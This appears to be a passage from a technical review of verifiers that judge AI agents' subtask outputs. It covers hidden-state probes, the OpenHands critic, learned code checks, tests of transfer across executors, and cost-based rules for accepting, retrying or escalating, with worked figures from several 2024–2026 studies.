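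Evidence from agents is scarcer and mixed. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether a model that makes decisions for an agent can detect whether the agent's last step took effect. On phone apps missing from the training data, probes on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that used only the text had 0.59. In cases where the record always claimed success, the probes beat the model's own final score by 0.16 to 0.24, so the hidden states here contained a lot of information that the score missed. However, the text classifier was a weak baseline, and an outside language model reading the same screen descriptions might have done as well as the probes.

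In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an outside language model, GLM-5.1, monitored GLM-4.7 as it searched the web for answers to difficult questions. Halfway through a run, the monitor predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's stated confidence was the better predictor, with 0.933 against the monitor's 0.806. The second comparison is more relevant to subtask verifiers, which normally score finished work. But the monitor apparently didn't see the final answer, which it would have needed to check. The result may also be specific to search, where an agent can often detect whether it has found what it was looking for. Kaddour and colleagues found that stated confidence was barely informative on software tasks.

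In software runs, early hidden states gave the acting model no clear advantage either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far, which an outside observer can also count. The baseline's pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher at all four checkpoints, although neither method could separate good from bad attempts at the same task.

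Verifiers without access to an executor's hidden states can also judge long runs well enough to be useful. Rahman and colleagues trained one, Scout, on runs by several families of models. When Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same candidate command-line runs, Scout picked successful ones more often (90.2% against 84.3%). Rahman and colleagues didn't hold out any executors, so the result doesn't show whether Scout transfers to new ones.

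For short answers, the argument fails because a capable outside model can usually make up for lacking the executor's private information. For long runs, the question is open because none of these studies compares a probe on the executor with an equally strong outside model that reads the same complete run. Even if private information does help, a probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model, so every new executor needs a new probe. A developer can at least try a text-reading verifier with a new executor without retraining the verifier.

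### The OpenHands critic

In real use there is no answer key, and users seldom say whether an agent's work was correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a verifier on conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source software agent. They divided each conversation into segments that start with a user's request and end when the agent says it has finished, so each segment resembles a subtask set by a person. The data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

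The label comes from what happened to the code afterwards. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, a proposal that others review and may merge into the main codebase. Wang and colleagues traced the changes in each pull request back to the segments that produced them and calculated

code survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change ÷ all lines the segment added or modified.

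If an agent wrote 50 lines and 30 of them remain, survival is 0.6. The best version of the verifier counted a segment as successful only if survival was 1. This label is more specific than whether the pull request was merged, which is the same for every segment that contributed to it. It is still only a stand-in for correctness, because a bug can survive unnoticed and a user may rewrite good code for style. Only 4% of the segments have this label.

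To learn from the other 96%, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features of a segment. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, such as its tone or a request to undo the changes, and two describe technical faults. OpenAI's o3 model annotated all the segments without access to the outcomes. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the features and the success label together from the segment's record. The features serve as extra training targets, unlike those in VeriLA, which are inputs. Segments average 38,000 tokens, and the verifier cuts off the beginning of any longer than 64,000, so the user's request may be missing from the longest ones.

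Several features correlated differently with success on benchmarks and in real use. On SWE-bench, a set of software tasks with automatic tests, runs with an incomplete implementation were 21 percentage points less likely to succeed than other runs, but in real use they were 1 point more likely to succeed. Runs in which the agent repeated a failed action at least three times were 20 points less likely to succeed on SWE-bench and 6 points more likely in real use. Runs in which the user asked to remove or undo the work, which happens only in real use, were 13 points less likely to succeed.

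A verifier trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance in real use, with an AUROC of 0.48 for predicting whether a pull request would be merged and 0.45 for code survival. It had far less training data, 4,238 runs, and had learned to predict whether code passes tests, not whether a user keeps it. The result shows that benchmark labels were a poor substitute for this target, but not how much of the failure came from the tasks, the executors or the label.

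Training on real segments raised the AUROC for code survival to 0.65 with the success label alone and to a still modest 0.69 with the 24 features. Of the segments the verifier accepted, 60% were successful, compared with 54% of all segments.

### Gains on one model, losses on another

Wang and colleagues next used their verifiers to choose between attempts at SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each attempted every task four times in OpenHands. For tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with choosing at random. The AUROC is for all the runs together.

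| Training | AUROC | Best of 4, Sonnet | Best of 4, Opus | Best of 8, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.59 | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real use, success label only | 0.62 | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real use with features, all code must survive | 0.62 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Real use with features, at least half must survive | 0.66 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Real use with features, predicts survival as a number | 0.62 | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

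Without the features, the verifier trained on real use had the largest gain on Sonnet but did worse than random choice on Opus. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned cues specific to one model, and that the features made it more robust. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. At most 148 tasks had mixed results, so the standard error of a success rate is at least about 4 points, and a measured gain of 2.6 points on Opus could be due to chance. Both executors also belong to the same model family.

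Three of the verifiers had an AUROC of 0.62, but when they chose among eight candidates, their success rates were 63.6%, 73.8% and 45.6%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Here too, a pooled AUROC didn't predict how well a verifier would choose between attempts at the same task.

The last column probably reflects which model produced a run as well as how good the run was. The verifier in the bottom row was slightly better than chance when it chose among Sonnet's runs or among Opus's, but 12.3 points worse than chance when it chose among both. The most likely explanation is that it tended to choose runs by the model that failed more often on these tasks. Much of the 15.9-point gain may likewise come from choosing runs by the more successful model, since the verifier with that gain improved on chance by only 2.6 to 3.9 points when it chose among a single model's runs. Wang and colleagues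 don't report the obvious baseline of picking a random run by the better model. Over all 500 tasks, including those where every attempt had the same result, selection raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

### Learned code checks

An executable check should transfer between executors more easily than a score, because 12 + 3 isn't 16 whichever model wrote the 12. But somebody has to write the check. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, use labelled outputs to learn which checks to write. A language model proposes several small sets of Python functions, each of which tests one property of an output. The method scores every set as

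F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility,

where F1 measures agreement with the labels and exploration favours sets that the search has seldom revised. Feasibility is 1 if the set recognises more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones, and 0 otherwise. The search takes the set with the highest score, shows a language model some of its mistakes, and asks for up to three revised versions. After 20 rounds it returns the best set found, which contained one to six functions in every test.

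For the first duck-egg subtraction, an early set of functions might check only that the output contains a number. After this set wrongly accepts 12, the model might add a function that checks whether the output plus 3 equals 16. A language model still extracts the numbers from the text before the functions run, so an unfamiliar writing style could cause extraction errors.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka learned the checks from GPT-4.1's outputs and applied them unchanged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The table shows the F1 of the final sets when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checks.

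| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks, on GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4's checks, on Flash-Lite | Gemini's checks, on GPT-4.1 | Gemini's checks, on Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.801 | 0.748 | 0.625 | 0.773 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.640 | 0.588 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | 0.851 | 0.497 | 0.964 | 0.743 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 0.426 | 0.371 | 0.815 | 0.795 |

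Most of the scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 0.851 to 0.497 on tool calls, is probably not a failure of transfer. The published scores are consistent with an F1 averaged over correct and incorrect outputs. GPT-4.1 solved 61.7% of the tool-call tasks, so a set of checks that rejects everything has an F1 of 0 on correct outputs and 0.554 on incorrect ones. The average is 0.277, the exact score of two of the five initial sets. On Flash-Lite's outputs, rejecting everything would give 0.497 if about 99% of them were wrong, and four of the five initial sets scored exactly that. GPT-5.4's checks therefore seem to have rejected all of Flash-Lite's tool calls, nearly always rightly. This test can't show whether the checks would accept a correct call, and Gemini's 0.743 must depend on very few correct calls.

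The two executors also answered the same questions. The GPT-4.1 scores come from the outputs that guided the search, and the Flash-Lite scores come from new outputs for those questions. A function suited to these questions could therefore score well on both executors but fail on new questions. AIME contributes only 60 problems, so its scores are noisy. For example, checks written by Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.515 on GPT-4.1's answers and 0.916 on Flash-Lite's. The results are encouraging for executor transfer, but they don't measure performance on new tasks.

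### A fair test of executor transfer

A test of transfer has to hold out tasks as well as executors. If the training data include one model's labelled answers to a question, the verifier can learn the right answer and use it to judge other models' answers to that question. The developer should therefore split the tasks into training and test sets first, and use the same split for all executors. This allows four measurements, one for each combination of seen or unseen tasks and seen or unseen executors.

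| | Executors seen in training | New executors |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of a familiar kind | Reference point | Effect of the executor |
| A new kind of task | Effect of the task | Combined effect |

"New executor" can mean several things, and each calls for its own comparison.

- **Family.** Models from one developer often share training data and mistakes. A verifier that has learned from one Qwen model may find the next one familiar, so the test should leave out whole families.
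- **Strength.** A stronger executor has a higher success rate, and its mistakes can be harder to recognise. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure after ten turns with a within-task AUROC of 0.636 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but 0.569 for one with 405 billion. The test should include executors stronger than any in the training data, since developers usually upgrade.
- **Scaffold.** The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that one model solved 24.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one scaffold and 35.0% with another. The number of runs that ended without any code change fell from 155 to 64.

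The *CoTrace* figures show why a change of scaffold can hurt a verifier even when the agent improves. On the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a verifier could reject 155 of the first scaffold's runs simply because they contained no code, and 51% of the remaining runs were correct. With the second scaffold, only 64 runs contained no code, and 44% of the rest were correct. To separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, a test needs the same model in different scaffolds and different models in the same scaffold.

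The developer should compute AUROC separately for each executor and then average the results. If the executors' outputs are pooled, a verifier can score well by recognising which model wrote an output. This may have happened with the OpenHands critic. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a pooled AUROC of 0.568 across 17 models using only the model's identity. When the verifier selects between attempts at a task, all the attempts should also come from one executor.

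Three baselines help interpret transfer results. Comparison with a verifier trained on the new executor's own outputs shows how much performance is lost in transfer. Comparison with a strong prompted judge shows whether training a verifier was worthwhile. The third baseline ignores the output and scores it by how often the other executors solved the same task. This baseline may be hard to beat because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The test should therefore also include separate results for tasks where the new executor's outcome differs from that of most others. However, selecting tasks this way penalises any verifier that relies on task difficulty.

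The same design could show whether agents have useful private information. It would test a probe on each of two similarly strong executors, using complete runs by both. As with Llama and Qwen, the comparison would measure whether each probe does better on its own model's runs after accounting for general ability. The runs should include tasks that depend on memory, where this advantage seems most likely.

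Finally, a test needs enough executors, because thousands of outputs from two new models give precise results for those two but little evidence about others. If the loss in AUROC varies between executors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average loss is 0.035 with two executors and 0.016 with ten. Xiao and colleagues held out two models, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested one new executor, and Wang and colleagues compared two models from one family in one scaffold.

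## Accepting, retrying or escalating

A verifier's score matters only if it changes whether the system accepts an output, retries the subtask or escalates it. The best choice depends on how likely the output is to be correct, the resources a check would take and the harm a mistake would do.

### A cutoff from costs

Suppose a check costs 1 and always corrects an error, while an undetected error costs 20. If an output is correct with probability p, accepting it costs 20 × (1 − p) on average. Accepting is cheaper than checking when

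20 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.95.

The general cutoff is 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an undetected error. If a check costs 1, the cutoff is 0.80 when an undetected error costs 5 and 0.99 when it costs 100. A system can therefore use one verifier with several cutoffs, such as a low one for an easily repeated search and a high one for a payment.

If the stronger model can also be wrong, the cutoff for accepting an output depends on how often it is right. Suppose escalating costs 1, a wrong output costs 20, and the stronger model is right 90% of the time. The expected cost of escalating is then 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3, so the system should accept any output with more than a 0.85 probability of being correct. If the stronger model is right only half the time on a subtask, the expected cost rises to 11 and the cutoff drops to 0.45. The system therefore also needs an estimate of how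 well the stronger model would do, which a score for the executor's output doesn't provide.

These cutoffs work only if the score is calibrated. If outputs that score 0.96 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one costs 4 on average, four times as much as checking it. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average extra cost per decision from miscalibration is at most the cost of an undetected error times the average error in the probabilities. If an undetected error costs 20, an average probability error of 0.05 could add up to 1 per output, as much as checking every output. ECE can understate that average error because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out.

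Retrying a subtask can be cheaper than checking its output. Suppose a check costs $1, a new attempt costs $0.10, and accepting a wrong output costs $20. If outputs that score above 0.95 are right 98% of the time, accepting one costs $0.40 on average. A system that retries can accept the new output if it scores above 0.95 and check it otherwise. If the chance of such a score is *a*, the average cost in dollars is 0.1 + 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*), which is less than the cost of checking the first output when *a* is above 1/6. This requires scores that are calibrated for second attempts, which come disproportionately from hard subtasks.

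### Ten subtasks at 95%

If ten independent subtasks each succeed with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For all ten to succeed 95% of the time, each would need a probability of about 0.995. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that at 0.99 per step, the chance that every step is correct falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that small improvements per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Under the same assumptions as above, raising the probability per step from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the number of steps at which the chance falls below one half, from 69 to 139.

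Compounding errors also change the cutoff for accepting an output. If a failed plan means a loss of 20 however many errors it contains, accepting all ten outputs loses 20 × 0.40 = 8 on average, while checking all ten loses 10. Accepting them all is therefore better than checking them all, although the plan fails two times in five. Checking one output is also worth less if the other nine go unchecked, because correcting it saves the plan only if those nine are right, which happens 63% of the time. The cutoff for that output falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

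The 60% figure assumes that subtask errors are independent. If all ten subtasks use the same price lookup and fail only when it breaks, and it breaks in 5% of runs, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If no two subtasks ever fail in the same run, their 5% failure rates add up and the plan succeeds only 50% of the time. The plan's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95% when each subtask succeeds 95% of the time.

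If 0.95 is the chance that a subtask succeeds when all earlier outputs are correct, multiplying gives the right answer, about 60%, without assuming independence. If 0.95 is an average that includes runs already spoiled by an earlier error, the chance of success after correct inputs is probably higher, so 60% is probably too low.

Errors seem to cause further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which inserting wrong earlier outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. Most of the other evidence is observational, so task difficulty may explain part of the pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, and describes outcomes as either fine or badly derailed.

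Recovering from errors raises the success rate. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 30.5% of runs with an error still succeeded. If plans with an error succeeded that often, the success rate would rise from 60% to 72%. In a simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

Errors in the scores compound too. If a verifier gives ten outputs 0.95 each but they are right only 85% of the time, it overestimates each output's chance of being correct by 0.10, and multiplying the scores overestimates the plan's chance by 0.40. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), expected calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole runs when step confidences were multiplied. In the one condition with a measured positive correlation between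 step errors, overconfidence added 0.468 to the estimate for the run, while dependence between steps added only 0.048. The steps there could affect each other only through a shared context, so dependence may matter more in real agents. A model trained to combine the step confidences removed most of the error, which suggests that fixed rules like those in VeriLA need at least calibrated subtask scores.

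### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. If the executor is right 70% of the time, then out of 100 outputs the verifier accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones, so 91% of accepted outputs are correct. If the executor is right only 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct outputs and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones, so only a third of accepted outputs are correct. In both cases, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, but those odds start at 7 to 3 for the first executor and 1 to 9 for the second.

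If the system retries until the verifier accepts an output, or until it has used N attempts, the chance that it ends with a correct output is

(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where *a* is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this formula for attempts that are independent once the task is fixed. More attempts raise the chance of accepting something, but they can't raise the result above a ÷ s, the share of accepted outputs that are right.

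| Executor is right | Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct output | Ends with a wrong output | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 1 | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| 70% of the time | 3 | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| 70% of the time | 10 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% of the time | 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 10% of the time | 3 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10% of the time | 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |

Retrying helps the good executor a lot. With the poor one, it mostly turns rejections, which the system could have escalated, into wrong outputs that the system passes on. At the costs in the first example, this verifier's approval isn't enough to accept an output from either executor, because even the good executor's approved outputs are correct only 91% of the time, below the 95% cutoff. To reach the cutoff with this verifier, an executor would have to be right at least 81% of the time before verification. For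 the executor that is right 10% of the time, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of incorrect outputs.

Real systems have a mix of easy and hard subtasks, and the hard ones make up a larger share of each round of retries. Suppose the executor is right 70% of the time on half of the subtasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Outputs accepted at the first attempt are right 75% of the time, compared with 64% at the second and 52% at the third, even though the executor and verifier stay the same. A system that applies the same cutoff to every attempt should therefore use the attempt number as a feature.

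In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in short programming problems. They resampled programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. As attempts increased, wrong programs made up a growing share of those that passed the original tests, because the remaining problems were harder. This share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for some weaker models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain. When a correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero.

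Their results also show a limit to how much retries can improve a cheap executor. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries.

Iyengar reports a result that seems to contradict this: the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can hold because Iyengar's percentages are shares of wrong programs, not of accepted programs. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, presumably because they are nearly right, but it writes so few of them that most of its accepted programs are correct. A developer who upgrades the executor should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again. For verifiers that return a score, resetting the threshold may be enough. With a fixed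 threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

Rejecting an output is also wasteful if the system has no alternative. In Iyengar's analysis, an agent with one attempt solved 32.5% of software tasks. Submitting only the patches that a verifier scored above 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected correct patches. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. This analysis counts a rejected patch as a failure, so a strict threshold may still help with one attempt if the system can escalate rejected patches.

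### Errors the verifier can't see

The 20% of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts are rarely a random sample. Suppose the executor of the first duck-egg subtraction makes two kinds of error. In 80% of its errors, it returns something other than a number, which the verifier always rejects. In the other 20%, it also subtracts the muffin eggs and returns 9, which the verifier always accepts. Retrying removes the first kind of error but not the second, so every error left when the system stops is a 9, and running the same verifier again won't catch it.

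If the verifier's mistakes were random instead, a second check would help. Requiring two approvals would reduce the share of wrong outputs accepted from 20% to 4%, and the share of correct outputs accepted from 90% to 81%. For the executor that is right 10% of the time, 69% of accepted outputs would be correct, up from 33%.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of making one such call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Additional calls reduce the best achievable precision on a task whenever they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. Here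 the factors were 1.052 and 1.026, but final accuracy barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

Choosing the output with the highest score has a similar weakness, because with many candidates the top score may belong to an especially convincing error instead of a correct output. Picking answers by Weaver's combined score was 86% to 93% accurate on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that judges had accepted. On the science questions it was about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer.

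People who check only the final figures may miss these errors too. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted as the number of samples grew. Unless the verifier has another kind of evidence, the system should escalate after a small fixed number of retries. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled pilot to choose the number of attempts and checks. Plans chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

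### R2V Agent's learned escalation

A system can also learn when to escalate. In R2V Agent, a small model with 7 to 14 billion parameters carries out a task and can hand single steps to a stronger model. At each step:

1. The small model proposes five actions, and a verifier scores them.
2. A small neural network, the router, receives 15 features, including token entropy, the spread of the verifier's scores, agreement between the five actions and the step number.
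3. The router estimates the probability that the small model will fail the task if it continues.
4. If this probability reaches the threshold, the stronger model chooses the action. Otherwise, the system carries out the small model's highest-scoring action.

The system escalates to the stronger model when the predicted probability of failure is at least (cost of the stronger model − cost of the small model) ÷ cost of a missed failure. This is the earlier cost rule, expressed in terms of failure. If the models cost 50 and 1 per step and a missed failure costs 98, the threshold is 0.5. Training also penalises routers that do badly in the worst fifth of simulated disturbances, such as broken tools and missing observations, even if they do well on average.

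The verifiers are handwritten programs that vary greatly in quality. The programming verifier runs a quick test and inspects the code's structure. The household-chores verifier checks for signs of progress and for repeated actions, and the command-line verifier searches the terminal output for success and error messages. The table averages results over four small models.

| Tasks | Verifier's AUROC | Small model alone | R2V Agent | Steps escalated | Stronger model alone |
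|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 0.856 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | about 0.78 | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% | 98.7% |
| Command line (TerminalBench) | 0.508 | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% | 98.1% |

Hemadri and colleagues don't compare the router with random escalation. As a rough estimate, sending 41.7% of the household tasks to the stronger model at random would give a success rate of about 79%, and sending 33.9% of the command-line tasks would give about 87%. The router did much better in both cases. A router that used only token entropy never escalated on the household tasks, so it gained nothing there. Handwritten rules reached 95.0% on the command-line tasks, slightly more than R2V Agent, but escalated 66.0% of steps.

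The command-line verifier's average score over a run was no better than chance at separating successful from failed runs (AUROC 0.508), yet its scores seemed to help the router. For one small model, removing them lowered success from 95.7% to 90.6% and escalation from 16.3% to 2.2%. The router also used the spread of scores at each step, which may be more informative than the average. But Hemadri and colleagues didn't retrain the router after removing the scores, so the drop in success may only show that the router escalates too rarely when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

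The success rates may also be optimistic. Hemadri and colleagues list the evaluation as an offline stage that takes less than a minute on ordinary processors, so the figures probably come from recorded runs rather than live handovers. In a live run, the stronger model would have to continue from whatever state the small model had left. The labels also count every step of a failed run as a failure, so the router learns to predict whether the small model will fail, not whether the stronger one would succeed from that point. This matters little here, because the stronger model solved over 98% of the tasks, but on harder tasks the router could escalate many steps from which the stronger model would also fail.

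### Agents' reports as noisy evidence

R2V Agent makes a separate decision at each step. An orchestrator, the part of a system that assigns work to agents and tools, could instead keep a running estimate of whether an output is correct and update it with every new report. Papamarkou and colleagues propose doing this with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the output is correct ÷ chance of this report if it is incorrect)^α.

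The exponent α is a reliability weight, with the report ignored at α = 0 and counted in full at α = 1. The orchestrator learns a verifier from past tasks by mapping each kind of report to how often it accompanied a correct output, so the language models themselves don't have to reason in a Bayesian way.

Suppose the executor is right 70% of the time and a judge with the error rates above approves its output. The estimated probability that the output is correct then rises from 0.7 to 0.91. If a second, independent judge with the same error rates also approves, it rises to 0.98. If the judges share some of their errors and α is set to 0.5, it rises only to 0.96. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, α should be 0 and the estimate stays at 0.91.

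The same estimate can be used to decide whether to consult a second judge. When the estimated probability that the output is correct is 0.91, accepting it has an average cost of 1.74, so the system would check it instead, at a cost of 1. Suppose consulting a second judge costs 0.1. If that judge is independent of the first, it approves the output 84% of the time, which lowers the average cost of accepting to 0.41. The system checks the output in the other 16% of cases. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.84 × 0.41 + 0.16 × 1 ≈ 0.6, so the system should consult the second judge. If the second judge only repeats the first one's verdict, the system still has to check the output, and the total cost is 1.1 instead of 1.

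The result therefore depends on knowing how much the judges' errors overlap. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest weighting each agent's reports by how well its past reports predicted outcomes. This would give two independent judges the same weights as two copies of one judge if their records were equally good. They acknowledge that correlated reports can make the orchestrator overconfident, and suggest modelling the dependence or reducing the weights. Their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the full method beats a simple cutoff.

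### How E-valuator sets its threshold

A cost-based cutoff doesn't limit the share of successful runs that a system stops by mistake, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, worked here with 100,000 runs. A verifier scores 99,000 of them at 0.005 and 1,000 at 0.5. Because the scores are calibrated, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second succeed. Stopping every run that scores 0.01 or less would end about half of the successful runs (495 of 995).

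Checking after every step makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten checks had an independent 5% chance of stopping a successful run, the system would stop about 40% of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues propose E-valuator, a method that limits the false alarm rate over the whole run. It works with any verifier that scores a run after each action.

The developer first records the sequence of verifier scores s₁, s₂, … for each run in a set, labels each run as a success or a failure, and splits the set in half.

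**2. Estimate the density ratio.** After step t, the method calculates

Mₜ = (density of s₁, …, sₜ among failed runs) ÷ (density of s₁, …, sₜ among successful runs).

A value of 6 means that such a sequence is six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. The developer doesn't have to estimate the two densities, because by Bayes' rule the ratio equals the odds of failure given the scores, times the overall odds of success. The developer can get the odds of failure from a logistic regression for each step, fitted on the first half of the runs. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and the regressions give one run a 60% chance of success after step 1, 40% after step 2 and 20% after step 3. The ratio is (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1 after step 1, 2.25 after step 2 and 6 after step 3.

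**3. Set the threshold on successful runs.** For each successful run in the second half, the method records the highest ratio that the run ever reached. A new run triggers a false alarm only if it succeeds and its own highest ratio exceeds the threshold, so these maxima show how high the threshold has to be. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With n successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where k is the smallest number for which

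P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

With 100 successful runs and α = δ = 0.1, k is 95, so the threshold is high enough to spare at least 95 of those runs. Aiming for 5% on the calibration runs, instead of the 10% that α allows, leaves a margin for sampling error.

**4. Monitor new runs.** The system stops a run as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the method stops at most a fraction α of successful runs. This guarantee holds even if the estimated ratios are poor, because the method sets its threshold using those same estimates on successful runs.

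The calibration set has a minimum size. Even the highest threshold, the largest of the n maxima, works only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.1, this gives 21.9, so the developer needs 22 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run. All 22 must be in the second half of the data, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 88 labelled runs, and one that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 440. If the 10% limit on false alarms has to include the chance of a bad calibration sample, α and δ must add up to 0.1. Sadhuka and colleagues use 0.09 and 0.01, which requires 49 successes.

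If the density ratio were known exactly, the method wouldn't need successful runs to set a threshold. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a successful run's ratio ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α, so a threshold of 10 would keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%. Estimated ratios don't have this property. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the calibrated threshold replaces the exact guarantee with one that holds for most calibration samples, but can catch more failures.

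### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.592 to 0.700. E-valuator stayed within the false alarm limit on all six. The table shows one result on HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
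|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score, with a cutoff of 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's own score, with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The two methods that caught more failures exceeded the limit. The calibrated threshold on the verifier's own score stayed well within it but missed most failures, perhaps because many of a judge's scores are identical and tie at the threshold. But a limit of 40% is very high. If 60 of 100 runs would have succeeded, E-valuator would stop about 19 of those along with 31 of the 40 failures.

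Stopping an agent early saves tokens but loses some runs that would have succeeded. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. This was a small gain, since skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy for the same tokens. Its best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Neither result includes retries, which could recover some of the lost successes.

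On MATH, many alarms came after the first action. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first action matters, but the verifier may instead have been detecting hard problems. If so, an alarm is a reason to escalate rather than retry.

### Missed failures and changed conditions

E-valuator's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A method that never stops a run has no false alarms and misses every failure, and E-valuator comes close to this if the verifier's scores look the same for successful and failed runs. Missed failures are the more harmful mistake when deciding whether to accept an output. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can swap the roles of success and failure, so that the method sets its threshold on failed runs and limits the share of failures it misses. It then no longer limits false alarms.

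Even the swapped guarantee doesn't ensure that accepted outputs are usually right. The verifier in the retry example accepted only 20% of incorrect outputs, but two thirds of the outputs it accepted from the weaker executor were wrong. A developer also needs the executor's success rate to work out how likely an accepted output is to be right.

The false alarm rate is also an average over all successful runs. If a tenth of those runs are web searches and the rest are arithmetic, a system could stop every successful search and still meet a 10% limit. Separate thresholds for each type of subtask would prevent this, but each type would then need at least 22 successful runs of its own.

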